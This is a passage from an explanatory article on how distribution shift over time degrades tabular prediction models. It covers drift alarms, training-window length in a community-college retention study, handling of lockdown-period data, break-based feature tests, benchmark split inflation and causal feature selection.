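and gives a warning below 0.95 and an alarm below 0.90. In the lockdown example the error rate doubles from 28% to 56%, the average gap shrinks from 3.6 cases to 1.8, and the ratio for lockdown cases is 0.43. In the label-shift version the error rate rises only to 31%, but the ratio is 0.89, so that sets off the alarm too. EDDM gives the same alarm for both, although the feature has lost information only in lockdown.

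An alarm also doesn't identify which feature changed, why it changed or how long the change will last. Many systems respond by discarding the old model and training a new one on recent cases, which can make predictions worse. In some of Barboza and colleagues' simulations, a decision tree that restarted after each alarm did worse for a while than one that kept learning. These detectors also suit payments or clicks better than credit or school dropout, where errors become known years later.

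### When older data help and when they hurt

Once a team knows that something has changed, it has to choose how far back its training window should go. Yao and colleagues studied this choice by simulating 50 periods of 5,000 cases with 19 features. They tested a logistic regression on the last period and kept adding older periods to its training data.

| What changes over time | Effect of adding older data |
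|---|---|
| Nothing | A small gain at first, then none |
| The features only | Almost none |
| The relation to the outcome only | None at first, then a steady loss |
| Both | A loss, but a smaller one |

Covariate shift probably did so little harm because the simulation produced its outcomes with a logistic formula, and Yao and colleagues fitted the same kind of model. A model whose form matches the data in this way can learn the right weights from any mix of cases. Models of real data lack this advantage, so covariate shift can do them more harm. Liu and colleagues trained income models mostly on people aged 25 or younger and tested them mostly on older people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the loss came from a change in P(Y|X).

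Yao and colleagues then used the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. For each college, they predicted which of the 2021 entrants would return the following autumn. The shortest training window covered only the 2020 entrants, and the longest went back to 2010. Adding older data made little difference at some colleges and produced a steady but modest gain at others. At the rest, the AUROC rose and then fell as the window grew.

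Across all the colleges and windows, neither covariate shift nor concept shift had a significant effect on AUROC. But when the researchers divided the training sets into thirds by size, more concept shift was associated with a lower AUROC in the largest third (coefficient −0.54, p = 0.003). They suggest that results from small training sets are too noisy to show this effect.

That is plausible, but they looked for it only after the main test had found nothing. The windows also overlap, since each contains all the shorter ones from the same college, so the results are less independent than the p-value implies. Large training sets also tend to reach furthest back, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of age. In the largest sets, the researchers also found a positive interaction between the two kinds of shift. In their equation, this means that the two shifts together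 do less damage than the sum of their separate effects, as the simulation also suggests, but the researchers took it to mean that the shifts compound each other.

The results for fairness were clearer. The model's AUROC differed more between groups of students defined by race and gender when concept shift also differed more between them (p = 0.002). Differences in covariate shift showed no such relationship (p = 0.92).

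Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rule for where to cut the training window. A college can find its own cut-off by training a model on each of several windows and comparing the models on the latest year with known outcomes.

### Five ways to treat an unusual period

Every window in that study included the students who entered in autumn 2020, so the study can't show whether a college should leave out a pandemic year. The lockdown example can illustrate how this choice could affect predictions. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 students from before lockdown and 1,000 from during it. The table gives the risk of depression that a logistic regression would predict for a student at home.

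| Treatment of the lockdown data | After normal life returns (true risk 67%) | In a new lockdown (true risk 41%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 48% | 48% |
| Drop | 67% | 67% |
| Give a quarter of the weight | 57% | 57% |
| Mark with an indicator | 64% | 42% |
| Train separate models | 67% | 41% |

Keeping the data assumes that the future will be a mixture like the past. That assumption would be exactly right if students' habits settled halfway between the two periods. If the old habits return, a model with a 50% cut-off flags nobody.

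Dropping data from an unusual period assumes that the period won't come back and has had no lasting effects. Guttman-Kenney did this by using pre-pandemic data to simulate credit reporting. Hubbard and Amponsah instead dropped everything before autumn 2020, assuming that the new habits would last.

*Weighting them down* is a compromise for people who don't know which future to expect, and the training data can't determine the right weight. The weight has to be applied to the errors on those cases, not to the feature values as it was in Munich.

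*An indicator* is a column that marks which cases come from the unusual period. Using one requires somebody to know when to switch it on again. A plain logistic regression with an indicator also assumes that the period changed everybody's odds by the same factor. That is false in the example, where the model predicts a 13% risk for students who go out during lockdown, but the true risk is 25%. Decision trees can avoid this assumption by learning different rules for each period. Indicators suit changes with dates set by law. For example, a lender could mark the months when the government kept missed student-loan payments out of credit files, so that the model learns that "current" was weak evidence of repayment in those months.

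*Separate models* give the best figures in the table because the example has plenty of students in both periods and only one feature. But GLOBEM's lockdown year had only 137 students and hundreds of possible features. Separate models also don't help in the first weeks of a new kind of disruption, because neither model fits the new conditions.

How much outdated data a model trains on matters, not only whether it trains on any. Barboza and colleagues built a generator from the first half of a record of Australian electricity prices and added its artificial cases to the training data of several models. When labels arrived late, adding 100 artificial cases raised one model's accuracy over the next two days from 71.8% to 80.8%, while adding 10,000 lowered it to 61.0%. They suspect that the generator was reproducing outdated patterns. However, each figure comes from only 100 predictions, and another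 model did better with 5,000 artificial cases than with none.

### Testing across a known break

Past disruptions allow a direct test of which features are fragile:

1. Pick a break with a date that comes from outside the data, such as a lockdown order or a new law.
2. Train the model on cases from before the break and hold some of them back. Holzinger and Colletti held back 30% of every period, to have a fair baseline for the later loss.
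3. Test the model on the held-back cases and on cases from after the break.
4. Remove one group of features, retrain on the same earlier cases and test again. Repeat for every group.
5. Do all of this around the same date in an ordinary year, to see how much the model would have aged anyway.

These invented AUROCs show how to interpret the results.

| Features used | Before the break | After the break |
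|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| All except location | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| All except phone use | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| All except sleep | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Location added 0.03 before the break and subtracted 0.04 after it, so the old model would perform better without it. Phone use added about as much as before. To learn whether location has lost its information or only changed its meaning, the team can train two new models on cases from after the break, one with location and one without. If location helps the new model, its meaning has changed and it needs new weights. If it doesn't help, the team needs other features.

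Removing one group of features at a time shows whether that group still improves a model's predictions, whereas feature attributions only show what the model relies on. But this test can miss features that stand in for each other. Wi-Fi networks and GPS both reveal that someone is at home, so removing either may make little difference even when removing both makes a large one. Detecting small differences also requires many cases with the outcome, and the 22 deaths in Munich's first wave were too few.

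### How much ordinary tests overstate accuracy

Most published tests shuffle the data and set aside a random part, so a model trains on cases from the same weeks it is tested on. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets commonly used to compare methods for tabular data. In 53 of them the data may have drifted over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to test for it. They assembled eight industrial datasets with such dates, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and grocery delivery times. Testing on later data changed the ranking of the methods and shrank XGBoost's lead. Boosted trees and simple neural networks did best, while more elaborate networks that had done well on shuffled data mostly lost their advantage.

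Random splits overstate a model's performance more on some tasks than on others. In *Aeolus* (2025), a set of flight-delay data, testing on a random split instead of on later flights raised the AUROC of seven models by 0.057 on average. One plain neural network scored 0.645 on the random split and 0.600 on the later flights, so nearly a third of its apparent advantage over guessing came from the split. Its accuracy was 69% in both tests. For predicting clicks on advertisements, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) found an inflation of only 0.014 to 0.016 when the test data came right after the training data. On other days it ranged from 0.009 to 0.019.

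A time-based split can still give misleading results. *Beyond IID* (2026) points out that the same groups can appear on both sides of the split, as the students did in GLOBEM's within-year test. These benchmarks also mostly measure gradual change. A model that loses 0.015 in an ordinary fortnight may lose far more when a law takes effect.

Time-ordered data also show that similarity is a poor guide to which old cases to use. *TabDivER* (2026) studies pretrained models that predict each new case from a selection of past ones. On six of the TabReD datasets, choosing the most similar past cases often brought in outdated ones, whose labels no longer fitted. One model, which can take in many past cases at once, did better with a random selection.

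### Do causal features last longer?

In theory, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should age well. Barboza and colleagues prove that the relation between an outcome and its *complete* set of direct causes stays the same unless the way those causes produce the outcome changes. Such a model of depression would not use staying home as a feature, because staying home is an effect of depression.

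Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested whether models that use only causal features hold up better in new settings. For each of 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they picked the features that plausibly cause the outcome and compared models trained only on those with models trained on all the features. The models with all the features were more accurate in every task, in both the original setting and the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to the new setting. Methods designed to find causal features automatically did no better.

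*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the chosen causal features had undergone concept shift, while some of the others had stayed stable. On this view, the theory's conditions weren't met, so the theory remains untested. This doesn't help anyone choose features, because real tabular datasets rarely contain every cause and nobody knows in advance which relationships will stay stable.

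Papers on newer methods report better results. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal diagram to build new features from old ones, and kept 91% to 95% of its performance when moved from California to other states or from 2014 to 2018. The change of years is a mild test, because Ding and colleagues' ordinary income model also lost little accuracy between 2014 and 2018. The stronger evidence is that features a rival method built from correlations alone did worse than the raw data in two of the three moves.

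*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) looks for a set of features that keeps prediction error low on average and similar across environments, such as years or places, without having to identify causes. It reports better predictions under shift. But a feature can look stable across ten ordinary years and fail in the first week of a lockdown. The method can detect this only if its environments include a lockdown. This is a good reason to store data from unusual periods, even if the working model doesn't train on them.
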